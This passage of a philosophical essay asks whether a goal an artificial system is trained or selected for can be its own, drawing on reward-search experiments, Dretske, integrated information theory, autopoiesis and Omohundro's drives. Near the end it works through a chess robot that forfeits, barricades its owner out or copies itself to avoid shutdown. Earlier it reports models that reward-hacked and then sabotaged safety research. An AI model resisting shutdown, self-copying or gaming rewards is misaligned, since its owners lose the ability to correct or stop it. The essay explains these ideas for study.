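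In one experiment, the learner lives on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every step on which it isn't hungry. Eating stops its hunger for one step. It can't eat while it is thirsty, so drinking affects fitness only by making eating possible. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The locations of food and water differ between lives, so the learner has to find them for itself.

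The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, letting learners live for 75,000 steps with each. The best one was:

| State | Fitness gained per step | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows count the same toward fitness, but the best reward function gives them different rewards. A drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average. Over ten hungry steps, the learner loses 0.5 in reward if it is thirsty and 0.1 if it isn't, so a drink is worth about 0.4 even if no meal follows. A meal is worth slightly more, since it raises the reward for one step from −0.01 to at least 0.5.

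Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst, and performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions kept the learner free of thirst for much more of its life, but it ate too little. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty brought a reward of 0.6, eating could lower the learner's reward, and it would earn more by staying near the water.

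Fitness itself isn't the best thing to reward because the learner is slow and its life is short. If only eating is rewarded, a thirsty learner gets nothing for drinking until it has also reached the food. Two neighbouring corners are at least five moves apart, and the chance of still not being thirsty after five moves is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A learner that is still exploring will usually take much longer and arrive thirsty. With the penalty for thirst, drinking improves the reward immediately. Given unlimited time, the learner would probably discover the value of water anyway, and a learner that already understood thirst wouldn't need the penalty. The best reward function therefore depends on A as well as on F.

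A second experiment separates reward from fitness further. The learner can open boxes, but they contain no food for the first 10,000 steps of its life, so it cannot gain any fitness during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions still penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open, and the learner spent this period opening boxes without any expectation of food. This improved its fitness later, because it already knew what to do when food appeared.

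### Selection and programming in one formula

Suppose a programmer had chosen the four rewards in the table by intuition. The learner would have the same A and the same *r*, so in any environment it would make each choice with the same probability as the learner whose rewards came from the search. If the source of a goal matters to agency, then it must matter as a fact about the learner's history, since the two learners have the same behavior and internal mechanisms.

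The histories do differ. A programmer has foresight, can reward F directly, and normally wants F, whereas nobody in nature does. Selection also need not find r*, since a reward function can spread by being better than its current rivals.

Singh and his colleagues' search falls somewhere between testing designs and natural selection, but it is closer to testing designs. They stated the fitness function F explicitly and tried every candidate reward function in turn, and their learners never reproduced. In Ackley and Littman's world, nobody gave the creatures a score, and selection happened because some left descendants and others didn't.

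In the theory, F can be any function that turns a history into a number. Suppose F is the number of chess games that a learner wins in its lifetime. The formula still defines a best reward function, which might well not reward winning. A slow learner could do better with a reward of 9 for capturing a queen, because captures happen much more often than victories. Selection for winning at chess would then produce a system whose goal is to capture pieces, just as selection for leaving descendants produced a bacterium that swims towards aspartate.

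This substitution shows that the relation between a selection criterion and a goal is the same for chess and for survival. It doesn't show that either system is an agent, because the theory assumes from the start that A is one. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) uses evolutionary ideas to address other problems in reinforcement learning, but argues that evolutionary theory isn't enough to define an agent. For that, it turns to theories in which motivation comes from keeping the body's internal conditions stable.

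In a simulation, a programmer has to write the rule that enforces the goal, whether it is "delete the creature when its energy reaches zero" or "delete the creature when it loses a game." Outside a simulation, an animal that doesn't eat will die without anyone keeping score, while losing at chess is fatal only if somebody makes it so. Anyone who thinks survival is special because nature enforces it will therefore have to look at physical systems, not simulated ones.

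Some researchers who evolve artificial creatures treat survival as special. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey writes that terms such as "goal" and "desire" are appropriate only for living creatures, whose primary goal is survival and whose other goals derive from it, though he cautiously allows them for artificial creatures too. This view is hard to reconcile with his method, which he calls philosophy of mind "with a screwdriver". He argues that if a simple robot shows foresight or purposeful behaviour, then whatever the robot lacks can't be essential for it. By that reasoning, a robot that evolved to do something other than survive, and did it purposefully, would show that purposeful behaviour doesn't require survival as a primary goal.

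### Training a network

Like natural selection, training a neural network uses a criterion to shape a system, though it usually adjusts one network instead of choosing among many. The resulting system may pursue something else. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation* when the system remains competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe a now-classic experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the network still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Training had not favoured getting the coin over going to the end, because both had earned the same reward. When the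 researchers put the coin in a random place in a small share of the training levels, the network missed it less often.

Reward has a different role in the coin game than in the hunger and thirst experiment. In that experiment, the reward function was selected for fitness, and the learner then pursued the reward. In the coin game, the reward is the criterion that shapes the network, and the network may not pursue it. So there can be a mismatch between fitness and reward, and another between reward and what the learner ends up doing. A creature in Ackley and Littman's world could have both. Its inherited evaluation might be a poor guide to survival, and in a new place its learned habits might not lead to what that evaluation favors.

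A later result with language models shows that a selection criterion can determine even less about the goals it produces. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but did not acquire the wider misbehaviour. Cheating earned reward in both cases, so the rewarded behaviour alone doesn't show what a model has come to pursue.

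If training leaves a network with a goal that its programmers never intended, Arthur Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions all come from its programmer becomes harder to defend. But an unintended goal isn't automatically the network's own, just as a misprint in a recipe doesn't belong to the recipe in any interesting sense. There are three philosophical and scientific accounts of what else a system needs for a goal to be its own.

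### Dretske and learning

Fred Dretske thought that reasons belong to an individual only through its own learning. Suppose a rat has an internal state that occurs when a certain light is on. Food follows the light, and the rat learns to press a lever whenever the state occurs. What the state indicates now helps explain why it makes this rat press the lever. If the connection between the state and the pressing had been innate, what the state indicates would explain only why the rat's ancestors did well. Dretske therefore held that beliefs and desires explain learned but not innate behaviour, and he didn't think there could be innate beliefs. He accepted that people could build a machine that acquired meanings of its own, but not one that had them from the moment it was built.

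A conventional chess program fails this test. It values a queen at 9 because its programmers knew that queens win games, so the reason is theirs. AlphaZero does much better, because it came to value certain positions after they had led to victories in its own games. It didn't learn to value victory itself, which its programmers scored as +1, but a rat's liking for sugar is also unlearned.

A newly hatched cuckoo does worse than AlphaZero on Dretske's test, because it ejects the other eggs before it could learn what they are. On Dretske's view, the reason for ejecting them isn't the cuckoo's own. So a designed system that plays chess can have its own reasons for what it does, while an animal doing something that helps it survive may have none. The test ignores the content of the goal, and it doesn't sort systems by whether they were designed or produced by selection.

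Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the later period when using it wrongly counts as a mistake. Any such line looks arbitrary for animals, but this is less of a problem for AlphaZero, because its programmers stop training at a definite moment.

Daniel Dennett objected to Dretske that selection does over many generations what learning does in one lifetime. If trial and error can give meaning to a rat's learned states, it should also be able to give meaning to a cuckoo's innate ones. Dretske could answer with Elliott Sober's point that selection removes individuals without changing them, so no cuckoo ever began to eject eggs because of what its own experience had taught it about them.

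A copied network is a harder case for Dretske's theory. If someone loads AlphaZero's trained weights onto a new computer, the copy will play just as well without having learned anything itself. It would be strange to say that only the original has reasons for its moves. Dretske might reply that the copy, unlike a cuckoo, inherits its reasons from a system that did learn. But then an individual can have reasons without any learning of its own, which conflicts with his theory.

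### Albantakis's two animals

The neuroscientist Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, looks at a system's present organisation instead of its history. Her "animats" are simulated animals with at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. Blocks fall towards an animat one at a time, and it has to catch those one unit wide and avoid those three units wide. Its fitness is the number of blocks it handles correctly. Albantakis let 50 populations evolve for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake.

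Albantakis compares two of these perfect animats. In one, signals travel only forwards, from the sensors through the inner elements to the motors. In the other, two inner elements also feed back to each other. The same selection process, with the same criterion, produced both animats' behaviour. The statement "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" describes both perfectly, but she thinks it does so only from an observer's point of view.

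She uses integrated information theory to find out what exists from the system's own point of view. This theory of consciousness includes a mathematical account of how the parts of a system constrain one another. For example, an element might switch on only if both of its inputs were on. The two inputs could have been in any of four states, but only one of these is possible if the element is on, and three if it is off. The element's state therefore carries information about its causes, whether or not anyone observes it.

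A system is *integrated* if every part constrains the rest and the rest constrains it. The theory measures this as Φ (phi), roughly the information lost by cutting the system at its weakest point. In the animat without feedback, nothing later in the chain affects what comes before it, so Φ is zero. Albantakis describes it as a cascade of switches with no boundary of its own. In the other animat, the two elements that feed back to each other have a Φ above zero and form a small unit with a boundary, which excludes the sensors and motors.

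Albantakis does not conclude that the integrated animat has goals, because its inner unit has at most three mechanisms, which she considers far too few. She claims that a system must be integrated to have goals of its own, and that integration can't be inferred from successful behaviour. This test does not depend on what the goal is or where it came from, so a creature that evolved to play chess could pass and one that evolved to stay alive could fail.

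A goal's content could still matter indirectly, if some goals are harder to achieve without integration. Six of the 13 perfect populations had feedback, so it gave no obvious advantage in this simple world. The animats evolved more integrated brains in a harder version, where they had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5. Feedback lets a small brain do more. But Albantakis accepts that a large enough brain without feedback could in principle perform any task, so evolution tends to produce integration when tasks are harder, but no particular goal requires it.

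The main difficulty is that using Φ to decide whose goals are whose requires accepting integrated information theory, or something like it. The theory is controversial, and a critic may see no reason why two systems that respond identically to everything should differ in whether they have goals. Albantakis also says that information must be physically present to have causal effects, but her animats exist only as numbers in a computer whose physical circuits are arranged quite differently. Strictly, her verdict applies to a physical device wired like the integrated animat, rather than to a simulation of one.

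### Van Hateren and reproductive fitness

Dretske and Albantakis don't care what a goal is about, but it matters a great deal in the theory J. H. van Hateren proposes in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (2015). Van Hateren wants to explain how something inside a system can be *about* something outside it without depending on human interpretation.

He distinguishes two quantities. An organism's true fitness is its expected rate of reproduction at a given moment, which falls when food is scarce and reaches zero when the organism dies. The organism also has an internal *estimate* of this rate. The estimate need not be a single signal anywhere in the body, and it can leave out relevant factors or include irrelevant ones. Its job is to control how much the organism changes at random, roughly as:

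amount of random change ∝ 1 / estimated fitness

If the estimate falls from 2 to 0.5, random change becomes four times as large. There is little reason to change when things are going well, but when they are going badly, staying the same probably means dying out, so even a random change is worth trying. Most changes make matters worse, but the few that help can spread quickly because reproduction multiplies them. Van Hateren reports that this works in evolutionary simulations, for changes within a lifetime as well as across generations.

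Similarly, *E. coli* tumbles more often as food becomes scarcer, although it responds to the decline rather than to low food levels themselves.

Selection favours organisms whose estimates of their own fitness are roughly correct. Van Hateren concludes that this estimate is genuinely about fitness and that keeping it high is the organism's ultimate goal. Everything else the organism pursues is a subgoal that gets its meaning from contributing to the estimate. An organism can also be wrong, for example by treating something harmless as a danger.

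Van Hateren contrasts this with robots that experimenters evolve to move quickly. The experimenter decides that fast robots will have more offspring, so speed is the experimenter's goal, and the robots have no estimate of their own fitness. Unlike a wild animal, they can't give up running fast if another way of life would serve them better, and he calls their goals "parasitic" on human ones. The same would apply to chess programs that reproduce only when they win.

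Van Hateren agrees that such a robot could be given an internal estimate of its speed that controls how much it changes, and cites a simulation with an arbitrary goal. But fast robots would still have to multiply. If they reproduce by themselves, their number of offspring will depend on much more than speed, so the estimate will no longer match their fitness and will lose its meaning. If people make the copies, the process depends on people again.

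The second half of this argument is less convincing than the first. Suppose a tournament organiser copies chess programs in proportion to their victories, and one program estimates its chances of winning and changes its style of play when they are low. Its estimate tracks what determines how many copies it will have, which is the same relation that was supposed to make an animal's estimate meaningful. Van Hateren can object that the organiser controls the copying, but farmers control which sheep breed, and he mentions animal husbandry himself as a case of controlled reproduction. It would be odd to say that a sheep's hunger means nothing to the sheep because a farmer chose its parents. He could reply that sheep at least do the reproducing themselves, but then the estimate's meaning would depend on the physical ability to reproduce, not on the match between the estimate and fitness.

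Van Hateren also argues that a goal unrelated to reproduction would not last, because goals themselves change in creatures that reproduce and evolve. Suppose some self-copying chess programs begin to give slightly less weight to chess and slightly more to making copies. They will leave more descendants, and after enough generations, chess will remain a goal only where it helps with copying. He expects this to happen faster in more intelligent creatures, because they are better at adopting new goals, and he isn't sure that anyone could permanently protect a goal from it. If he is right, how long a lineage keeps a goal depends heavily on what the goal is. But an early program that looks for checkmate and passes up chances to copy itself is still pursuing checkmate.

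## Machines built to keep themselves running

Van Hateren traced an organism's goals to reproduction. Another influential view traces them to *self-maintenance*, in which a system continually produces and repairs the parts and processes it needs to exist. A mule can't reproduce, but it will die if it stops maintaining itself.

### An existence that depends on activity

The philosopher Hans Jonas made the classic argument for this view in the mid-twentieth century. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, trace its roots to Immanuel Kant, who called an organism a "natural purpose" because it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive. The parts of a watch also work together, but no cog makes another cog, and the watch's purpose is to tell people the time. Kant doubted that we could know whether purposes really exist in organisms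 or only in the way we have to think about them, but Jonas thought we could know this.

Jonas started from metabolism. A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, but an organism constantly takes in new matter and gets rid of old, and it dies if the exchange stops for good. Its existence therefore depends on what it does. Because it can fail and needs things from its surroundings, those surroundings can be good or bad for it. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism has a point of view and a concern for its own existence. He argued that a machine with feedback has neither, because it exists whether it is running or switched off.

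Weber and Varela think Jonas lacked only a scientific theory of how a thing can produce itself. Francisco Varela had developed one in the 1970s with his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana, and they called it *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes its own components, including the boundary that holds it together. For example, a cell's metabolism makes its membrane, and without the membrane the chemicals would drift apart and the metabolism would stop.

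The weak point in Jonas's argument is the step from needing something to caring about it. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it is active, since its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, but few people think the wax matters to the flame. Jonas defended this step by appealing to experience. We know from the inside what it is like to want to go on existing, and he thought this lets us recognize the same striving in a bacterium that swims away from a harmful chemical. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) describes him as basing the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the study of experience from within, rather than on scientific explanation. That is little help to someone who sees the bacterium as only a circuit. The circuit also takes *E. coli* towards imitation aspartate that can't feed it, so an observer can easily see more striving in the bacterium than there is.

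### Three conditions for agency

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) try to define agency without appealing to experience. They review the definitions of "agent" used by roboticists and others, and find a shared idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They turn this idea into three conditions.

The condition of *individuality* requires a system to determine for itself where it ends and its environment begins. A pen, a lamp and a desk form a workplace only because someone uses them as one. If every boundary depended on an observer, the observer's own boundary would need another observer, and so on without end. A cell needs no observer to set its boundary because it builds its own membrane. This is a possible answer to Abel and his colleagues, who held that drawing an agent's boundary always requires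 a prior commitment.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of what it does. Supplying the energy isn't necessary, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. Statistics about who influences whom won't always help either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips fall in almost the same way, but only the diver is acting. With some details left out, Barandiaran and his colleagues write the difference as:

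dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the system and E is the state of its environment. In the first two equations, each affects the other. In the third, p is a condition of their interaction, and the change in p depends on the system. For example, p could be whether the diver's feet are on the rock, which the diver changes by jumping. Barandiaran and his colleagues admit that the person building the model often decides whether something counts as a condition of the interaction or as just another variable. So their second condition for agency may depend on an observer, even though they removed the observer from the first.

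The last condition is *normativity*, which means that an agent can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the agent itself. A cell can fail to keep itself going, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Defines itself as an individual? | Is the source of the activity? | Follows a norm of its own? | Agent? |
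|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell with substances drifting through its membrane | Yes | No | Yes, if this helps the cell | No |
| Person with a tremor from Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each verdict applies to one activity, so the person with the tremor is still an agent when she picks up a cup. Chess programs aren't in the table, but the paper concludes that a system is not a model of agency if it merely optimizes a function fixed from outside.

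The bacterium in the last row resembles *Azospirillum brasilense*, which is no longer attracted to a chemical once it can't use it. *E. coli* is a less clear case. Barandiaran and his colleagues say that a subsystem acts like an outside constraint on an organism if it follows a fixed norm regardless of the organism's current state, and they leave open how to treat reflexes. The circuit that takes *E. coli* towards imitation aspartate looks rather like such a subsystem. But they also hold that living things that have to regulate their interactions with their surroundings are agents, so *E. coli*, the most familiar example of simple agency, is a difficult case for their theory.

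The full definition that Barandiaran and his colleagues give is more abstract than their three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Anything alive meets this definition, but an agent need not be alive, because the processes could be patterns of brain activity or habits instead of chemical reactions. A habit can sustain itself by leading a person to do the things that reinforce it. They think robots might become agents this way, without a metabolism.

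### Making oneself

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that algorithms have no goals of their own because they do not make themselves.

He explains self-making through *constraints*, which are structures that channel physical and chemical processes without being used up by them, as an enzyme channels a reaction. In a cell, the constraints produce one another:

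1. Metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules.
2. These molecules fold and assemble properly only if the conditions inside the cell are right.
3. Pumps and channels in the membrane maintain those conditions.
4. The membrane, the pumps and the channels consist of molecules that metabolism has made.

This separates the cell from the candle flame, which doesn't make its own wick. According to Jaeger, a cell's primary goal is to continue this process, and nobody gave it that goal. People give an algorithm its objective, its data and the computer it runs on. He includes large language models, whose training objective can be as general as completing text, and says that adding more parameters won't change his conclusion. His claim is about how a system is organized, so the growing abilities of AI systems since 2023 don't refute it.

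Putting the algorithm in a robot doesn't make it an agent either. Engineers have to supply the sensors, the motors and the rules that connect them to the software, whereas a cell makes its own equivalents. Genes contain instructions for making enzymes, and the cell needs enzymes to read its genes, so its "software" and "hardware" produce each other. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate this circular organization, but he doubts a simulation could capture everything a living system can do. For a machine to be a real agent, its software would have to produce its own hardware, which would require new kinds of computer and much more adaptable materials. He thinks that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, they will do it in a biology laboratory.

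Jaeger's argument combines a claim about where goals come from with a claim about what sort of system has them. The first claim has the same problem as Arthur Samuel's view of the checkers machine, because natural selection is also outside the organism it shapes. Only the second claim, about self-making, distinguishes cells from computers.

Jaeger also observes that an algorithm spends no energy on staying in existence, and that we can store, erase and reload it without affecting how it performs. But microbiologists routinely freeze *E. coli* and thaw it years later. A frozen cell does nothing to stay in existence, yet it soon swims towards aspartate again once it is warm and fed. Perhaps a frozen cell is not an agent until it thaws, but then a stored program might also become an agent when it runs. It is better to compare a living cell with a running program, and in that comparison Jaeger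 is right that only the cell rebuilds itself.

*Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) also concludes that any agency a machine seems to have belongs to the people who made it. It adds that organisms are *historical*, meaning that every organism comes from an earlier one. A cell that chemists assembled from scratch would have no earlier organism to come from, but if it worked exactly like a natural *E. coli*, it would be odd to say that only the natural one was an agent. Barandiaran and his colleagues could count both as agents, since they use artificial protocells as examples of minimal agency. They would then have to accept that something people designed can have goals of its own.

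### Purpose from persistence

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell combines self-maintenance with natural selection. In *Can evolution explain free will?* (Mitchell, 2023), he describes living things as organized sets of processes that do work to stay out of equilibrium with their surroundings. Selection favours those that are better at persisting. Mitchell thinks purpose first appears here, because the organization is now *for* something. Organisms that could move had an advantage in a changing world, but they needed sensors and a way of deciding what to do. This produced agents, which act for reasons, and eventually humans, who can also think about their reasons.

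This is an attractive account of how purposes could arise without a designer, but "persisting" can mean that an individual stays alive or that its kind continues. The two can conflict, as they do when a male *Antechinus* mates until it dies. Jaeger addresses similar cases in a footnote, saying that when organisms sacrifice themselves, it is usually for their offspring or relatives. That is a good evolutionary explanation, but it appeals to reproduction, and self-maintenance was supposed to be enough to explain an organism's goals.

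In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a thesis that Mitchell supervised, Potter (2025) defines agency broadly as choosing and controlling one's actions based on one's own purposes, goals or reasons. This definition doesn't require the purposes to concern survival. A theory of self-maintenance could help explain what makes a purpose one's own, but it would need a further argument to show that only some purposes qualify.

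### Machines that regulate themselves

Engineers and scientists have been giving machines something like the goal of survival since the 1940s. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, whom Barandiaran and his colleagues list among the forerunners of their approach, finished a machine called the *homeostat* in 1948. He thought an organism had "essential variables", such as body temperature, that must stay within certain limits for it to survive. The homeostat had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet that represented one such variable. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch changed that unit's electrical connections to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. The switching continued until all four magnets settled. The units had 390,625 (25⁴) possible combinations of settings, and the machine could usually find one that worked even after Ashby had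 reversed a connection or tied two magnets together.

The homeostat changes at random when a magnet swings past a set limit and otherwise stays as it is. This is roughly how van Hateren thinks organisms respond to things going badly or well. But passing a limit doesn't harm the homeostat. The limits represent the conditions for survival only because Ashby said so, and he could equally have said they represented the acceptable range for a company's profits.

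A more recent approach builds bodily needs into reinforcement learning. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Integrating Reward Collection and Physiological Stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin defined reward as the reduction of a bodily deficit:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

D measures how far the body is from its ideal state. For several needs at once, such as food, water and warmth, their formula is:

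D = (Σ |ideal level − actual level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum is over the needs, and n and m control how quickly the deficit grows as the levels move away from the ideal. Suppose a robot has only one need, battery charge, with an ideal level of 10 units, and we choose n = 4 and m = 2. D is then the square of the charge's distance from 10, so the value of adding two units depends on how much charge the robot already has.

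| Charge before | Charge after | D before | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same two units add the most reward when the battery is low, and overcharging brings a penalty. The robot can't come out ahead by draining its battery and recharging it, because going from 10 to 4 subtracts 36 from its reward and going back to 10 adds back only 36. Keramati and Gutkin proved that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, maximizing total reward is equivalent to minimizing the total deficit over time, with later deficits also counting for less.

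Their theory is about animals, but the formula works for any quantity with an ideal level. If the robot's ideal is to win 10 games of chess a week, then going from four wins to six earns it a reward of 20. Keeping a quantity near a target is a different goal from making it as large as possible, but either goal can be about chess or about survival.

In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed going further by making robots vulnerable, though engineers usually try to make them tough. A robot with a soft body full of sensors could detect strain, tears and extreme temperatures, and would have to regulate its own condition to keep working. They hoped that being at risk would give such a machine something like feelings, which it could use to evaluate its situation. They also thought that acting as if it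 had feelings could make its behaviour more intelligent, even if it never had experiences like ours.

### From "win the game" to "keep the battery charged"

Suppose a programmer changes the goal of a chess program on a laptop from winning to keeping the battery charged. The program now searches through actions such as dimming the screen, closing other programs and asking the owner to plug in the laptop, and it picks the one with the best predicted effect on the battery. If selecting actions in pursuit of a goal is enough for agency, the program was an agent before the change and still is.

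Defenders of self-maintenance will mostly say that the laptop was not an agent before and is not one now. If its battery runs out, it will work again when somebody plugs it in. The programmer could add a rule that erases the program when the charge reaches zero, so that the program's existence depended on what it does. That would still not satisfy Barandiaran and his colleagues, because the program's processes would not produce or repair one another. The programmer would only have attached a penalty to an arbitrary number, and could attach the same penalty to losing at chess.

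Man and Damasio's robot comes closer, because a tear in its skin would damage it whether or not anyone had written a rule about tears. But unless it could make its own parts, it would be protecting a body that people had built and would have to replace. A robot designed to mine its own metals, make its own chips and replace its parts as they wore out might well meet the definition in *Defining Agency*. It would then be an agent because of how it kept itself in existence, even if its code never mentioned staying alive.

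These defenders care about how a system is constituted, not whether its objective function mentions survival. A system can have survival as its objective without being constituted in the right way. But their definition also requires an agent's adjustments to help maintain some of the processes that make it up. If the self-building robot played chess, the games might not count as agency unless they sustained something like a habit. This requirement does favour survival over chess, though it restricts what an action does for the system, not what the system represents as its goal.

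The defenders' best answer is that an organism must keep itself alive to have any goals at all. We can change a chess program's goal from winning to losing and run the new version on the same computer, but a cell that replaced self-maintenance with another goal would soon no longer exist to pursue it. This dependence also explains why the cell can fail by its own standard. Losing a game counts as a failure for the program because people have decided it does, whereas a cell that stops repairing itself falls apart regardless of what anyone has decided.

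Functionalists can reply that this doesn't explain why a goal requires self-maintenance. They hold that something is a goal because of its role in producing behaviour, not because of what the system is made of or how it stays in existence. The goal of winning determines which moves the chess program prefers, and it would do so in the same way if the computer also repaired its own chips.

Functionalists can also argue that falling apart is a failure only if staying together was already the aim. Defenders can point out that cells repair themselves when disturbed, but the homeostat also corrects disturbances, and defenders don't think that is enough to give it a goal. They have to claim that correcting a disturbance counts as pursuing a goal in the cell's case because the cell produces itself, and functionalists will ask why self-production should make that difference.

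Suppose doctors gradually replace a woman's organs, and then her brain cells, with artificial parts that do the same work but can't grow or heal, so technicians make every repair. She still plays chess, worries about her next move and regrets her mistakes. If her moves are still her own, then a being doesn't have to make and repair its own parts to own its choices. Barandiaran and his colleagues could answer that her habits and patterns of brain activity still sustain one another, even though her cells don't. That answer is reasonable, but it gives up the link with metabolism and leaves open whether the activity inside a computer could sustain itself in the same way.

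Self-maintenance seems to explain what is good or bad *for* a system better than it explains whether the system acts. Warmth is good for the kitten in the table, but Barandiaran and his colleagues agree that the kitten isn't acting when its mother warms it. A chess program seems to be the reverse, since it compares moves and selects one, but nothing that happens in the game is good or bad for it. It is harder to say whether the program's choices can be its own when it has nothing at stake, and people who doubt this often say that the program doesn't care.

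### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing whether computers could understand stories. He thought that following a story about shame or courage requires knowing what it is to care what sort of person one is, and that only a being that cares about who it is can care about things such as guilt, achievement or death.

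Haugeland's standard differs from Jonas's, since a bacterium maintains itself but doesn't care about who it is. Haugeland's probably excludes most animals, along with all the chess programs of his time. It also doesn't favour survival over chess, because someone can care a lot about being a good chess player and very little about living a long time. Neither giving the laptop a new objective about its battery nor making it easier to damage would meet this standard.

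"Caring" can also mean something less demanding. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, distinguish *cold* concerns from *phenomenal* ones. A parent who notices her children in the room knows they are there and also feels something. A cold concern involves only the information that something matters to one's goals. Botelho and colleagues try to build programs with cold concerns and leave the feeling for later research.

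Their program starts with no information about its own goals. It monitors its behaviour and infers what each action requires, what each action changes and what state its behaviour tends to bring about. If it keeps ending up with block A on top of block B, it can infer that this is its goal, and that moving block C off B was important because A wouldn't otherwise have fitted. Its limits matter too, because a program that could always achieve its goals would have nothing to be concerned about.

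Botelho and his colleagues respond to the objection that only living things can have concerns because only they need to survive. They reply that a bacterium also just follows rules, since its state and the forces of nature determine what it does. This answers anyone who thinks that a system that follows rules can't have concerns, but it doesn't answer Jaeger, who objects that programs don't make themselves. Botelho and his colleagues require that a system *recognize* that it has goals, which *E. coli* does not. A program that stacks blocks could therefore have cold concerns while a bacterium swimming towards food had none.

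However, they allow a program to see itself as pursuing a goal that plays no part in producing its behaviour. Such a program would be commenting on its own actions, and might be wrong. They also describe more sophisticated programs that adopt the goals they discover and change their behaviour to achieve them. It seems fairer to say that these have concerns, because what they take to be important affects what they do next. But they would still have only the information that a goal was important, and many people who say computers don't care mean that computers don't feel anything. In that sense, a program that knew its battery was low and felt nothing about it would care no more than one that knew it was losing at chess.

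## A chess robot that works out a reason to stay switched on

A programmer can give a machine the goal of keeping itself running, but a machine might also arrive at that goal on its own. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) opened a much-discussed paper with a robot that plays chess. He argued that unless its designers take special care, such a robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone else's safety.

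A robot that is off wins no games, so a robot that wants to win games should try to stay on. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, said that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this argument and explain it to his friends, while adults in Omohundro's audiences had stood up and shouted at him. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something in its goals contradicts them. Chess has no special connection to survival in his argument. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world, and added that he didn't care what the goal was.

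The robot's final goal is still to win at chess, and staying on is an instrumental goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the more general thesis that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and getting resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also defended this thesis.

### The robot's calculation

Suppose the robot has half an hour left in a game that it has a 90% chance of winning. In an hour, its owner will come to switch it off for good. If it stayed on, it would win another 1,000 games. It could forfeit the game and barricade the door, which has a 50% chance of keeping the owner out. Or it could forfeit and copy itself to a distant computer, which has an 80% chance of working, and the copy would win the 1,000 games instead. These numbers are invented for illustration.

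| Action | Expected wins, counting all future games | Expected wins, counting only the present game |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the game and let the owner switch it off | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Forfeit and barricade the door | 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 | 0 |
| Forfeit and copy itself | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | 0 |

If all future games count, the robot should copy itself. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping the owner out would be worth more than finishing the game, because it adds one expected win and gives up only 0.9. Neither survival nor the owner's safety has value of its own in this calculation. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) pointed out that a utility function that only counts chess victories gives no negative weight to murder.

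How useful copying is depends on exactly what the robot wants. If only its own victories count, copying is useless and the robot should barricade the door. Omohundro thought that a robot with copies would usually still protect itself, because it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

If only the present game counts, the robot should finish it and let the owner in. It would have a reason to keep him out only if he arrived before the game ended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee, which needs to survive only until it has done so.

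### Why a chess engine doesn't barricade the door

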